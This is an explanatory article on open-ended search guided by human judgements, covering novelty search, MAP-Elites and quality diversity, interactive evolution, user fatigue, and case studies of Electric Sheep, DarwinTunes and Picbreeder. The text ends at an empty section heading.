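# Steering open-ended search with human preference feedback

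## What is open-ended search, and why steer it with human judgements?

Open-ended search is computation meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things with no fixed final goal. These artifacts, as researchers call them, may be images, game levels, robot behaviours, theorems or training tasks for other programs. In most engineering searches, by contrast, an engineer writes down a score, such as the strength of a bridge per tonne of steel, and the algorithm looks for the design that scores highest and stops when it finds it. The usual models for open-ended search are biological evolution and human technology, both of which kept producing new forms without aiming at any particular one.

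Open-ended search developed in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. Researchers built simulated worlds where programs competed and reproduced, hoping to produce novelty. In one of these worlds, Tierra, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer. Lehman and Stanley (2011) recount in *Abandoning Objectives* that parasites evolved, then immunity to the parasites, but that Tierra and worlds like it all struggled to keep producing novelty. Because an open-ended search has no final goal, something else has to determine which artifacts it keeps and builds on, and human judgement is one candidate.

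### Novel and learnable, for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer needs two things: a statistical model that predicts coming artifacts from past ones, and a loss, which is a number for how wrong a prediction was. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the loss on artifact number $T$ when the observer has seen only the first $t$ artifacts. Novelty means that something harder to predict is always still to come:

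$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that a longer history always makes an artifact easier to predict. For every $T$ and every $t<t'<T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

($\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the artifacts.)

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows only static. Once the observer has learned the statistics of static, nothing on the screen is more surprising than what came before, so novelty fails. The second switches to an arbitrary new channel every so often. It stays surprising, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. An earlier definition, by Sigaud and colleagues in 2023, required only that something new to the observer keep appearing.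 Hughes and colleagues see it as an advantage of their definition that it can rule out the static.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. A system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. A mouse might find every design new but learn nothing from any of them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand every design but find none of them new, so the system would not be open-ended for either.

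The two conditions cover all future time, and no real run can last that long, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

The definition has no separate term for whether an artifact is interesting. Hughes and colleagues build this into the loss, which covers the features the observer has decided are useful to learn about. The observer must still settle the hard question of what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this later, when they warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. A stream of such theorems could well satisfy both formulas.

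### Novelty search, and the trouble with difference alone

The most direct way to build an open-ended search is to reward only difference. Lehman and Stanley's argument for this starts from a problem they call deception. Rewarding closeness to the goal can lead a search into a dead end, because the steps that reach the goal may look like steps away from it. They give the example of a finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping starts with pushing them together.

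Their algorithm, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm: it holds a population of candidates, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The score, though, has nothing to do with success at a task. It is the candidate's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared:

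$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour. A candidate far from everything already seen gets a high $\rho$, and if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, the candidate enters the archive too. The distance depends on a diversity metric, a measure of what kind of artifact something is, which the experimenter has to supply.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends that come close to the goal. They evolved neural networks to drive the robot out. The diversity metric was the robot's final position. In 40 runs of each method, an ordinary search that rewarded ending near the goal solved the maze three times, and selecting parents at random solved it four times. Novelty search solved it 39 times, although its score did not depend on where the goal was.

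They then removed two of the outer walls, so that the robot could wander into empty space. Novelty search now succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. In a closed maze, the easiest way to end somewhere new is to get better at avoiding walls, but in open space every slightly different heading leads to a new spot, and the robot learns nothing about mazes. Describing behaviour in more detail did not cause the same problem. In the closed maze, novelty search did about as well when they recorded up to 200 positions along the robot's path as when they recorded only the last one. So novelty is a useful guide when the environment limits the easy ways of being different.

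Open-ended domains mostly lack such limits. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and the agent can learn to make it, so filtering for novelty and learnability does not remove it. Such trivial variations are endless, and a search that cannot distinguish them from nontrivial ones can spend all its time on them.

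### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

Quality diversity (QD) brings back a measure of quality without returning to a single goal. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe its aim as a collection that is as diverse as possible and in which each member is as good as possible. Members compete only against others of their own kind. Lehman and Stanley had pointed out that it makes little sense to enter butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers in a single contest of speed. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, use portraits as an example. An ordinary optimiser searches for the picture most like the sitter, while a QD algorithm searches for a good likeness at each combination of palette, brushwork and degree of abstraction.

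A simple and widely used QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Suppose the artifacts are robot designs. The user chooses a quality score, say speed, and the dimensions along which designs should differ, say height and weight. Cutting each dimension into intervals gives a grid of cells, one for tall heavy robots, one for tall light ones, and so on. The program makes some random designs, places each in its cell, and then repeats four steps:

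1. Choose a parent. The program picks a filled cell at random and takes the robot stored there.
2. Vary it, by changing the design at random or mixing it with another.
3. Measure its kind. A simulation gives the new robot's height and weight, which determine its cell, and also its speed.
4. Keep it if it is the best in its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the new one moves in. Otherwise the program throws it away.

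The archive is the grid and its occupants. A slow robot stays in the archive as long as no other robot of its height and weight is faster, and its descendants may end up elsewhere in the grid. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen occupants on a task where small neural networks had to recognise patterns, and found that their lineages often passed through distant regions of the grid. On the same task, MAP-Elites even found a better network than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that was searching only for the best one. These results were preliminary and came from a draft, and Mouret and Clune said they would redo the experiments.

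What the algorithm tries to maximise is the sum, over all cells, of the best quality found in each. In the notation of Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, with $J$ for quality, $M$ for the diversity metrics and $C_1,\dots,C_s$ for the cells:

$$J^* = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\ \max_{x:\,M(x)\in C_i} J(x)$$

The value that a given run reaches is its QD score. Coverage is the share of cells that the run has filled. Take an archive of four cells where the best artifacts so far have qualities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 and the last cell is empty. An empty cell counts as zero, so the QD score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0 = 2.0, and coverage is 75%. If the search improves the 0.4 to 0.6, the score rises to 2.2 and coverage stays put. If instead it finds an artifact of quality 0.2 for the empty cell, the score also rises to 2.2, but coverage goes to 100%. (Mouret and Clune count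 only cells that it is possible to fill. If physics forbids any robot of the fourth kind, coverage was 100% all along.)

Filling every cell does not guarantee a high score. In one of Pugh and colleagues' mazes, a run of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells but scored only about 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, because many of the cells held robots that never left the first trap.

Both figures also depend on which dimensions the user chose. In the same experiments, searches that sorted robots by where they ended up kept finding routes through the harder mazes, while searches that sorted them only by the direction they faced during the run did worse at this than plain optimisation for the goal. Users can't avoid this choice by adding every dimension that might matter, because the number of cells grows exponentially. With ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions make 100 cells and seven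 make ten million. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis treat this growth as a basic limit of dividing the space into cells.

### Three kinds of human input

A QD algorithm therefore relies on a person to define, before the run starts, what counts as good and what counts as different. This is fairly easy for robots, since a program can measure speed and weight, but much harder for pictures or research problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or interest keep failing because the search finds artifacts that satisfy the formula but miss its point. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People can often recognise an interesting thing without being able to define it, so the alternative is to show them artifacts and ask for their judgements.

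Pugh and colleagues' runs took between 250,000 and a million evaluations each. Nobody will answer that many questions, so a method that relies on human judgements has to guide the search with only a few answers. Hughes and colleagues add that people can direct an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand what it produces, and that the system should bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to their attention. How people's answers affect the search depends on which of three main kinds of question they are asked.

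In interactive evolution, a person, rather than a formula, selects the parents of each new batch. The program shows a batch of images, the person clicks on one or more, and the program generates variations on those. The best-known case is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, group it with novelty search as a search with no objective set beforehand. A click doesn't record why the person chose an image, so the program breeds from it in the same way whether they found it beautiful or odd.

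When people rate or compare artifacts for quality, their answers change the quality score. A preference model trained on those answers can predict how people would judge artifacts nobody has seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chatbots, uses such a model. Ding and colleagues object that this method commonly pushes a system towards the average of people's preferences and reduces variety. In a QD algorithm, the predicted judgement replaces $J$. In the four-cell archive, this might change the 0.4 to 0.8 or put a different artifact in that cell, but it wouldn't move the borders between cells.

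A similarity judgement changes the diversity metric, and with it those borders. The person sees three artifacts and says which of two is more like the third, without judging which is better. Ding and colleagues use such answers to learn a diversity metric instead of writing one by hand. If people regard the artifacts of quality 0.9 and 0.7 as the same kind of thing, the two belong in one cell and only the 0.9 survives. The QD score then falls from 2.0 to 1.3, although no artifact has become worse. QD scores from before and after such a change are therefore not comparable, which matters for any experiment that compares a learned metric with a hand-made one.

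## How does a person steer evolution by picking favourites?

A session of interactive evolution is a loop that the user repeats until satisfied or tired. Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum (2018), in *Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations*, set out the version they use for breeding pictures, 3D shapes and animations:

1. Show. The program displays a batch of $N$ artifacts. The first batch is random.
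2. Pick. The user selects $M$ of them as parents, where $M$ is smaller than $N$.
3. Keep. The program copies the parents unchanged into the next batch.
4. Fill. For each remaining place, the program either copies one parent or crosses two, and then makes random changes to the result.

The program builds each artifact from its genes, which are stored numbers or formulas. Mutations are random changes to these genes. The user sees only the finished artifacts and doesn't need to know what any gene does.

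### From biomorphs to evolved formulas

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an early program of this kind for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he explains that he wanted to show how much complexity can come from many small selections in a row. His biomorphs are branching line drawings, grown by a routine that takes about nine genes. The genes control such things as the number of branches and, according to *Revived from near extinction*, their lengths and angles. The screen shows a parent surrounded by its mutated offspring, and the one the user picks becomes the next parent. Dawkins remembered eight offspring, which a note in the text corrects to fourteen, while Bullock (2006) describes the user choosing among nine drawings. *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack,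 2011) reports that at about the same time the artist William Latham was exploring sculptural forms in a similar way by hand, with a large sheet of paper and a die.

The user can choose only among the forms that mutation offers. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a later study of the biomorphs, found that random mutations produce simple shapes far more often than complex ones. In simulated populations, a moderately good shape that came up often could take over ahead of a better one that came up rarely.

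Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred 3D plants and abstract images. Each plant had 21 genes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With the settings Sims found useful, each gene of a child had a 20% chance of changing, by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction:

$$g_i' = \begin{cases} g_i + u, \quad u \text{ random in } [-0.4,\,0.4] & \text{with probability } 0.2 \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

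On average, about four of the 21 genes changed, some by a large part of their range. Sims notes that these rates are much higher than in nature. Users could also mate two plants. In the method Sims used most, each gene came from either parent with equal probability.

A fixed list of genes can never produce a feature that no gene controls, so for images Sims used formulas as genes. A formula takes a pixel's coordinates, X and Y, and returns a colour. A mutation can swap one function for another, turning the absolute value of X into the cosine of X, or wrap a piece in a new function, turning X into X × 0.3. Formulas can keep growing this way, but Sims set the mutation rates so that shrinking was slightly more likely than growing. Formulas would therefore tend to get longer only if the user picked the pictures that longer formulas made.

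Ordinary genetic algorithms use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more. Sims showed 20 to 40 candidates at a time, partly because a screen can't fit many more, and bred from only one or two of them.

### Fatigue, and how much a pick tells the program

By 2001 the method had spread well beyond art. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on subjects including hearing-aid fitting, industrial design, music and database search. In one experiment, people lit a computer-generated figure to give a chosen impression, either by setting the lights by hand or by judging lighting setups that a program evolved. The program helped people with little or no lighting experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage, since they knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

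User fatigue, which Takagi calls the biggest remaining problem, usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, repeat this range as the normal length of a session for one user. Sounds are more tiring to judge than pictures, because the user has to play them one after another and compare each with a memory of the last. But a fairly rough search may be enough, because any result the user can't tell apart from the ideal is as good as the ideal.

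Counting the possible answers puts a ceiling on what a program can learn in that time. Suppose each screen shows 15 images and the user picks one:

$$\log_2 15 \approx 3.9 \text{ bits per pick}, \qquad 20 \times \log_2 15 \approx 78 \text{ bits per session}$$

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 15 images gives at most 3.9 bits, and less if the program could have guessed the pick. Picbreeder lets users select anywhere from 1 to 14 of the 15 images it shows. That allows $2^{15}-2 = 32{,}766$ possible answers, or up to almost 15 bits a round and 300 in 20 rounds. The real figure is probably far lower, since users don't choose all of those combinations equally often.

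Both totals are far smaller than the 4.8 million bits needed to specify every pixel of a 500 by 400 image in 24-bit colour. Almost all the detail in an evolved picture therefore comes from the generator and from chance, while the person's picks steer how it changes. Secretan and colleagues illustrate the generator's contribution by comparing images with randomly coloured pixels, which are plain noise, with random outputs of Picbreeder's drawing networks, which already have visible structure but don't look like anything familiar.

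A user who rates all 15 images from 1 to 5, instead of picking one, can supply up to 35 bits of information a round. Takagi notes that rating gives a better search than picking but tires people more.

### Predicting what the user would choose

One response to fatigue is to bring in more people. Picbreeder lets users continue evolving images that others have published, a practice called branching. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people on online labour markets for their judgements. Other researchers have tried to get more useful input from each person.

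The simplest of these remedies is a coarser scale. People can't really tell a 62 from a 63 out of 100, and having to decide is tiring. Takagi reports that scales of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue in tests with people. The loss of precision slows the search, but in simulation the slowdown became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, and a real user would have stopped by then.

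In theory, predicting the user's ratings is more powerful. One system that Takagi describes estimates the scores of 200 candidates from their distance to those the user has already rated, then shows only the best ten. Another arranges the candidates on screen in order of predicted score, so that the user only has to compare neighbours. This second system predicted well in simulation, but a test with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. A faster-converging algorithm also made clear gains on benchmark functions without significantly reducing people's fatigue, although the only task was drawing faces.

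Takagi suggests that prediction is hard partly because a plain distance measure treats every feature alike, whereas the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression of a face far more than the hair and nose do. People also judge each candidate relative to the others in its generation, so a high rating in round 2 may not mean the same as a high rating in round 12. Kagoshima University's *User-System Cooperative Evolutionary Computation (CEUS)* points out that predictive methods need a certain amount of data to learn from, which is a problem when a whole session of single picks yields at most 78 bits.

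Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, had people rate a few representative candidates and used a program to estimate ratings for the rest. They report that the population stayed diverse and users stayed interested. They also found that preferences easily change during the interaction, so a model that fits someone's early choices may be wrong about later ones.

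More recent methods choose more carefully what to ask the user. *LAPPI* (2025) describes a shift from interactive evolution towards Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the user's preferences to decide what to ask next. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) combines an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, with a rule that favours the most informative questions. With simulated users, the combination scored 0.66 on a driving task, against 0.58 for CMA-ES alone and 0.01 for the rule alone, and the three ranked in the same order for designing robot faces and voices. A study with real users relied on self-reports because a person's true preference can't be measured directly.

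*QUIVER* (2026) puts fatigue into the search as a price. Each complex question costs the program

$$c(n) = c_0\,(1 + \alpha n)$$

where $n$ is the number of such questions the user has already answered and $\alpha$ sets how fast the user tires. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the 39th question costs nearly seven times as much as the first. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.15 in simulation, the program cut its questions of all kinds from 159 to 70, and its regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, rose from 0 to 0.14. That is an average of five runs that varied a lot, and the simulation assumes the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it.

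### Having the computer look for something different

Prediction is meant to show people more of what they already like. *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) instead uses novelty search to show them what they haven't yet seen. Novelty search gets lost in large spaces and people get tired, so each can compensate for the other's weakness.

The test again used a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. The user saw 12 robots at a time, each drawn as the trail it left, selected some, and pressed one of three buttons, Step, Novelty or Optimize. Step bred one ordinary generation. Novelty ran a novelty search in the background, starting from the user's selections, and returned 12 robots whose behaviour differed from what the session had already produced. Optimize ran an ordinary search for the goal. Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms solved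 each of two mazes five times. For comparison, five people did six runs per maze without the Novelty button.

| Average per solution | With Novelty | Without Novelty | Novelty search, no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: user choices | 30.1 | 148.8 | none |
| Medium maze: robots tested | 6,729 | 12,741 | 22,116 |
| Hard maze: user choices | 32.0 | 1,179.5 | none |
| Hard maze: robots tested | 7,481 | 24,447 | 33,320 |

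Users tended to press Novelty early and Optimize at the end, once they had a robot that could almost solve the maze. They solved the hard maze in under seven minutes on average. Without the Novelty button, sessions ran so long that people generally couldn't finish in one sitting.

The users could see the route through the maze, so Woolley and Stanley checked whether this explained their advantage by rewarding an automated search for each point it reached along the correct route. The search still had to test 22,594 robots on the medium maze and 26,954 on the hard one. They argue that people also notice things that would be hard to write into a score, such as a robot that doubles back on itself before returning to the right path. This seems right to me for mazes, but the comparison between the two groups of users is less clean than it looks in the table. The runs without Novelty also used a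 different mutation rate for Step, and the average of 1,179.5 choices has a standard deviation of 1,838, so a few very long runs probably account for much of it. A person breeding pictures also usually has no known goal like the maze's exit.

Kowaliw and colleagues tried a related idea on pictures. In their program, EvoEco, an image is the trace left by a few pixel-sized agents that wander across the screen and colour it as they go. The user sees 16 images and picks one per generation. The program breeds 15 of the next 16 from the pick, mostly by mutation and otherwise by crossing, and a special search supplies the last one. Each visitor got one of three kinds of search at random:

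- Creativity search looked for images likely to have unusual offspring. It made ten mutated children for each of 16 candidates and measured the children's variation in hue, variation in saturation and spread of brightness. It then counted how many of a candidate's children fell together in a region of that space where a sample of 1,200 earlier images had none, and took the candidate with the highest count.
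- Distance search made 160 mutants and took the one furthest from the stored earlier images.
- Random search put in a completely new random image.

The creativity measure follows Dorin and Korb's definition, under which a system is creative if it reliably produces patterns that earlier systems would rarely produce. It does not include any judgement of value.

Visitors to a website and a Melbourne gallery tried the program and rated the images on six five-point scales. There were 96 usable responses: 41 for creativity search, 25 for distance search and 30 for random search. On a scale where 1 is best, users scored the creativity of the suggested images at 2.23 with creativity search, 2.77 with random search and 3.13 with distance search. Creativity search beat distance search on three of the six scales, with p-values of 0.02 or less. The evidence that the creativity measure is better than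 choosing images at random is weak. Creativity search came out ahead of random search on only two scales, at p = 0.08 and p = 0.09, and with six scales there's roughly an even chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.1 by luck.

Distance search did worst, even though novelty search is also based on getting far from what came before. Kowaliw and colleagues think this is because it pushes the population away from the direction the user has chosen. Woolley and Stanley's users, by contrast, asked for novelty when they wanted it and got it near their own selections, which may be why it helped them.

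Users rarely picked the images that creativity search or distance search supplied. An unpicked image could still have an effect, because EvoEco sometimes crossed the user's favourite with the image it was replacing. But the median user stopped after 9.5 generations, so in a typical session creativity or distance search supplied only about ten of the roughly 150 images shown.

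## What happens when many people steer together?

One person tires after 10 or 20 rounds of picking, so an obvious remedy is to share the work among many people. They will disagree, so the program needs a way to handle conflicting choices. One design merges everyone's votes into a single score, which replaces the solo user's pick. Another lets each person copy someone else's work and take it in any direction, so nobody has to reconcile differing choices.

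Merging many people's votes can make the search very slow. The Living Image Project, which ran on the web from September 2006 to November 2007, showed all its visitors the same population of colour images and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. Each visitor could cast up to 25 votes a day. Secretan and colleagues report that the project collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and produced 25 generations, not many more generations than one person manages in a sitting. The voters also had no way to agree on a direction, so it was hard for any recognisable form to emerge.

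### Electric Sheep

Electric Sheep is a screensaver that the programmer and artist Scott Draves created in 1999. It plays abstract fractal animations, called sheep, and uses the idle computers it runs on to draw new ones. Draves describes the system as it stood in 2003 in *The Interpretation of Dreams*. Each sheep's genes are 120 numbers. The central server generates some sets of numbers at random, with rules to avoid malformed sheep, and breeds the rest from living sheep by mutation and crossing. Viewers can vote for the sheep on their screen with the up arrow or against it with the down arrow. Popular sheep live longer and are more likely to have offspring, and the server deletes old sheep without keeping a record of them.

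The server had room for about thirty living sheep, and a new one arrived roughly every five minutes, so the average sheep had about two and a half hours to live and collect votes. Votes were probably scarce, because a screen-saver runs when nobody is using the computer. On Linux, voting by key-press also required a special version of another program, which few users had, if any.

Draves (2005), in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, reports on 11 weeks of operation. The fitness score was based on votes, but users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the gene pool. He concludes that the system worked more as an amplifier of its users' creativity than as a genetic algorithm that optimises a score. If he is right, Electric Sheep is weak evidence for what merged votes can do alone, because some users were making sheep as well as judging them.

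### DarwinTunes, and why it stopped improving

DarwinTunes is a cleaner case because its listeners could only rate the music. In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) bred a population of 100 short sound loops from random beginnings and asked visitors to a website to score them from 1 to 5. According to Inside Science, each time listeners had rated 20 loops, the program randomly paired the best ten as parents and dropped the other ten. Offspring combined both parents' genes, with some random mutation. By the time of the paper, 6,931 listeners had made 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and the program had created 50,480 loops.

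According to OpenEvo's *Darwin Tunes*, the site averaged each loop's scores over several visitors. The totals come to about 1.7 ratings per loop, which suggests there was little to average. Listeners' preferences must have been combined mostly through breeding, when a loop that one listener liked mated with a loop that another liked.

The loops soon began to sound like music. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later discussion of how musical taste changes, describes it as striking that their harmony and rhythm moved towards what people commonly find pleasing in Western pop. In Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared the result to electronic dance music. The article adds that the kind of people who took part may have influenced the style.

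Then the improvement stopped. A natural guess is that the listeners had run out of agreement, or that the loops were already as good as four bars can be. MacCallum and colleagues tested what had happened with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{selection}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{transmission}}$$

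Here $z$ is some trait of a loop, such as the clarity of its chords, $w$ is its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is how much its offspring differ from it in that trait, on average. The selection part is positive when loops with more of the trait have more offspring. The transmission part is negative when offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the population averages 3.0 on some trait and the loops that get to breed average 3.4, so selection contributes 0.4. If the offspring average 3.3, transmission has lost 0.1 and the population has gained 0.3. If the offspring average only 3.0, the population has gained nothing, even though the listeners chose equally well in both cases.

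MacCallum and colleagues found that the stall happened mostly because offspring resembled their parents less faithfully. Scientific American gives two possible reasons: crossing may break up genes that work well together, or good loops may be very sensitive to mutation. The BEACON Center, summarising a commentary by the biologist Chris Adami, favours the first explanation. Rhythmic complexity and chordal clarity both made loops appealing and tended to occur together, so mixing two good loops probably separated these traits.

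So the stall shows a risk of keeping only the current population, but it isn't evidence that merging votes fails. With 100 places and about 20 new loops a generation, a loop lasted about five generations on average, and the offspring that replaced a good one could easily be worse. Picbreeder, by contrast, keeps every published image unchanged. Users who dislike all 15 offspring can also request a new batch or go back a generation, so they lose only a little time to a bad round of breeding.

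### Why an average favours compromise

The stronger objection to merging is about taste. Imagine two equally large groups of people rating three designs from 1 to 5:

| Design | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Design C has the highest average rating, so a search that selects by average continues from C, even though it is neither group's favourite. If the groups can branch instead, the first continues from A and the second from B, so each starts from a design it rates 5.

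The result depends on how evenly the groups divide. If a share $p$ of the raters belongs to group 1, A averages $1 + 4p$ and B averages $5 - 4p$, so C wins only when $p$ lies between 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the larger group's favourite wins, and the smaller group has to continue with a design it rates 1. When everyone must share one result, such as a poster for an office, C is a reasonable choice. But an open-ended search can keep more than one result, and discarding A and B loses each group's favourite.

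Lehman and Miikkulainen ran into this problem when they paid people to rate evolved images. In preliminary tests, averaging the ratings worked worse than counting favourites. Many of the interesting images divided raters, and averaging would have selected mediocre ones that most people found acceptable. They gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of raters who had scored it highest. In the table, this rule gives A and B half of the offspring each and C none. They give no figures for the preliminary tests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

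Counting favourites preserves divided tastes for a while, but all the raters still steer one small population, whose members may interbreed. Robert MacCallum has suggested grouping DarwinTunes listeners by preferred genre, but that would take millions of users. Picbreeder goes further and in effect treats every user as a separate group.

### How Picbreeder draws and grows its images

A Picbreeder image comes from a small network of mathematical functions called a compositional pattern producing network (CPPN). To draw the image, the program runs the network once for every pixel. The inputs are the pixel's coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and its distance $d$ from the centre. The outputs are its hue, saturation and brightness. In between, each node $j$ adds up what it receives, with a weight on each connection, and applies its own function:

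$$o_j = f_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,o_i\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of node $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$. The function $f_j$ is a sine, a cosine, a Gaussian (a bell curve), a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or the identity, which returns its input unchanged.

The choice of functions affects which kinds of pictures are easy to draw. A Gaussian such as $e^{-x^2}$ has the same value, about 0.78, at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$, so an image whose brightness follows it has matching left and right halves. One such function can produce both eyes of a face, so the network doesn't have to store the second eye separately. A sine rises and falls at regular intervals, so it produces stripes. Adding the two functions produces stripes that change in brightness towards the edges, a pattern that repeats with variation, like the fingers of a hand.

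Secretan and colleagues chose these functions because symmetry and repetition are common in nature, and left out effects such as blurs and fractals that some earlier art programs included. They concede that those programs produced images at least as attractive as Picbreeder's, but Picbreeder was unusual in how many of its pictures looked like something recognisable.

The networks grow by an algorithm called NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). It starts with very small networks. Mutations change the connection weights and occasionally add a node or connection. Each addition gives later mutations one more thing to vary, so the space of possible pictures expands. By contrast, a sheep in Electric Sheep has 120 numbers no matter how many generations came before it. NEAT's advantage is that it can begin in a small space that is easy to search and move to a larger one later, so nobody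 has to guess in advance how many nodes a picture of a face needs.

On Picbreeder, images with more generations behind them had larger networks. The number of generations had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of nodes and 0.97 with the number of connections. By 2010 the average published image's network had about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

Growth takes many generations, which is a problem if one person has to supervise them all. Branching divides them among users. When a visitor finds a promising picture on the site, the program can load a copy of its network and breed the first batch from that. The visitor picks favourites as usual and publishes the result as a new image linked to its parent. The parent stays on the site, where someone else can take it in another direction. In one example, a user needed 40 generations to evolve a landscape from a random start. Another user, who branched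 from an existing landscape, needed only 14 because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there.

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, recalls in his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment* that he branched from somebody else's alien face, hoping to evolve more alien faces, and ended up with a car. He says he would not have evolved the alien himself. He also reports that attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder images fail when those images are set as targets.

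### What three years of Picbreeder produced

The site opened on 1 August 2007. Three years later it held over 7,500 published images, the product of more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of the images were branches of another image. (Secretan and colleagues made 827 of the images themselves, mainly to get the site started, and could not remove them from the statistics.) By Stanley's count, the site had almost 10,000 images after seven years. The 2010 data show how much of an image's evolution happened before its last user arrived:

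| For each published image | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generations in the final session | 20.31 | 11 |
| Generations including all ancestors | 151.16 | 135 |
| Ancestor sessions | 9.75 | 7 |

People did not tire more slowly on Picbreeder, where a typical session was no longer than a single user's usual limit, but they could start from where someone else had left off. The table counts sessions rather than people, so some of these chains of sessions may be one enthusiast returning to the same picture. Users did branch from each other's images, and one family tree of images involved 30 users.

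Users could also rate images. Secretan and colleagues call an image top-rated if it has at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Of the 763 top-rated images, only 15 (1.97%) had evolved within 20 generations. One user working alone in an ordinary session probably could not have evolved the other 748.

Branching let people reach images they couldn't have reached alone, but images that had evolved for longer were not rated much higher. Top-rated images had an average of 153.92 generations behind them, compared with 151.16 for all images. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and rating was 0.088, so generations account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Network complexity was only slightly more closely related to rating, with correlations of 0.12 for nodes and 0.11 for connections. The average image had only 1.37 ratings, so the ratings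 are a rough measure and would hide part of any real relationship. But the number of people who branched an image was also nearly uncorrelated with its generations (−0.02, in a sample of images published within one month).

The family trees also give a reason for keeping unpopular images. A top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, against 0.09 for images in general, so good parents did help. But 0.37 children for each of the 763 top-rated images comes to about 280. The other 480 or so, more than 60%, had a parent outside the category or no parent at all. A site that let people branch only from top-rated images would have lost most of its top-rated images. Many of the parents outside the category may have had fewer than the three ratings needed to qualify, so their absence from it doesn't mean people disliked them.

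Picbreeder still averages people's ratings to decide what to display. The front page shows the top-rated images in order of their average, alongside the most branched, the best new ones and eight chosen at random. Design A from the earlier example, with two ratings of 5 and two of 1, would appear below the lukewarm C, but anyone who came across it could still branch from it. Display probably matters a good deal, since an average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for images overall. However, people may also have branched the top-rated images because they were good.

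### Who actually did the steering

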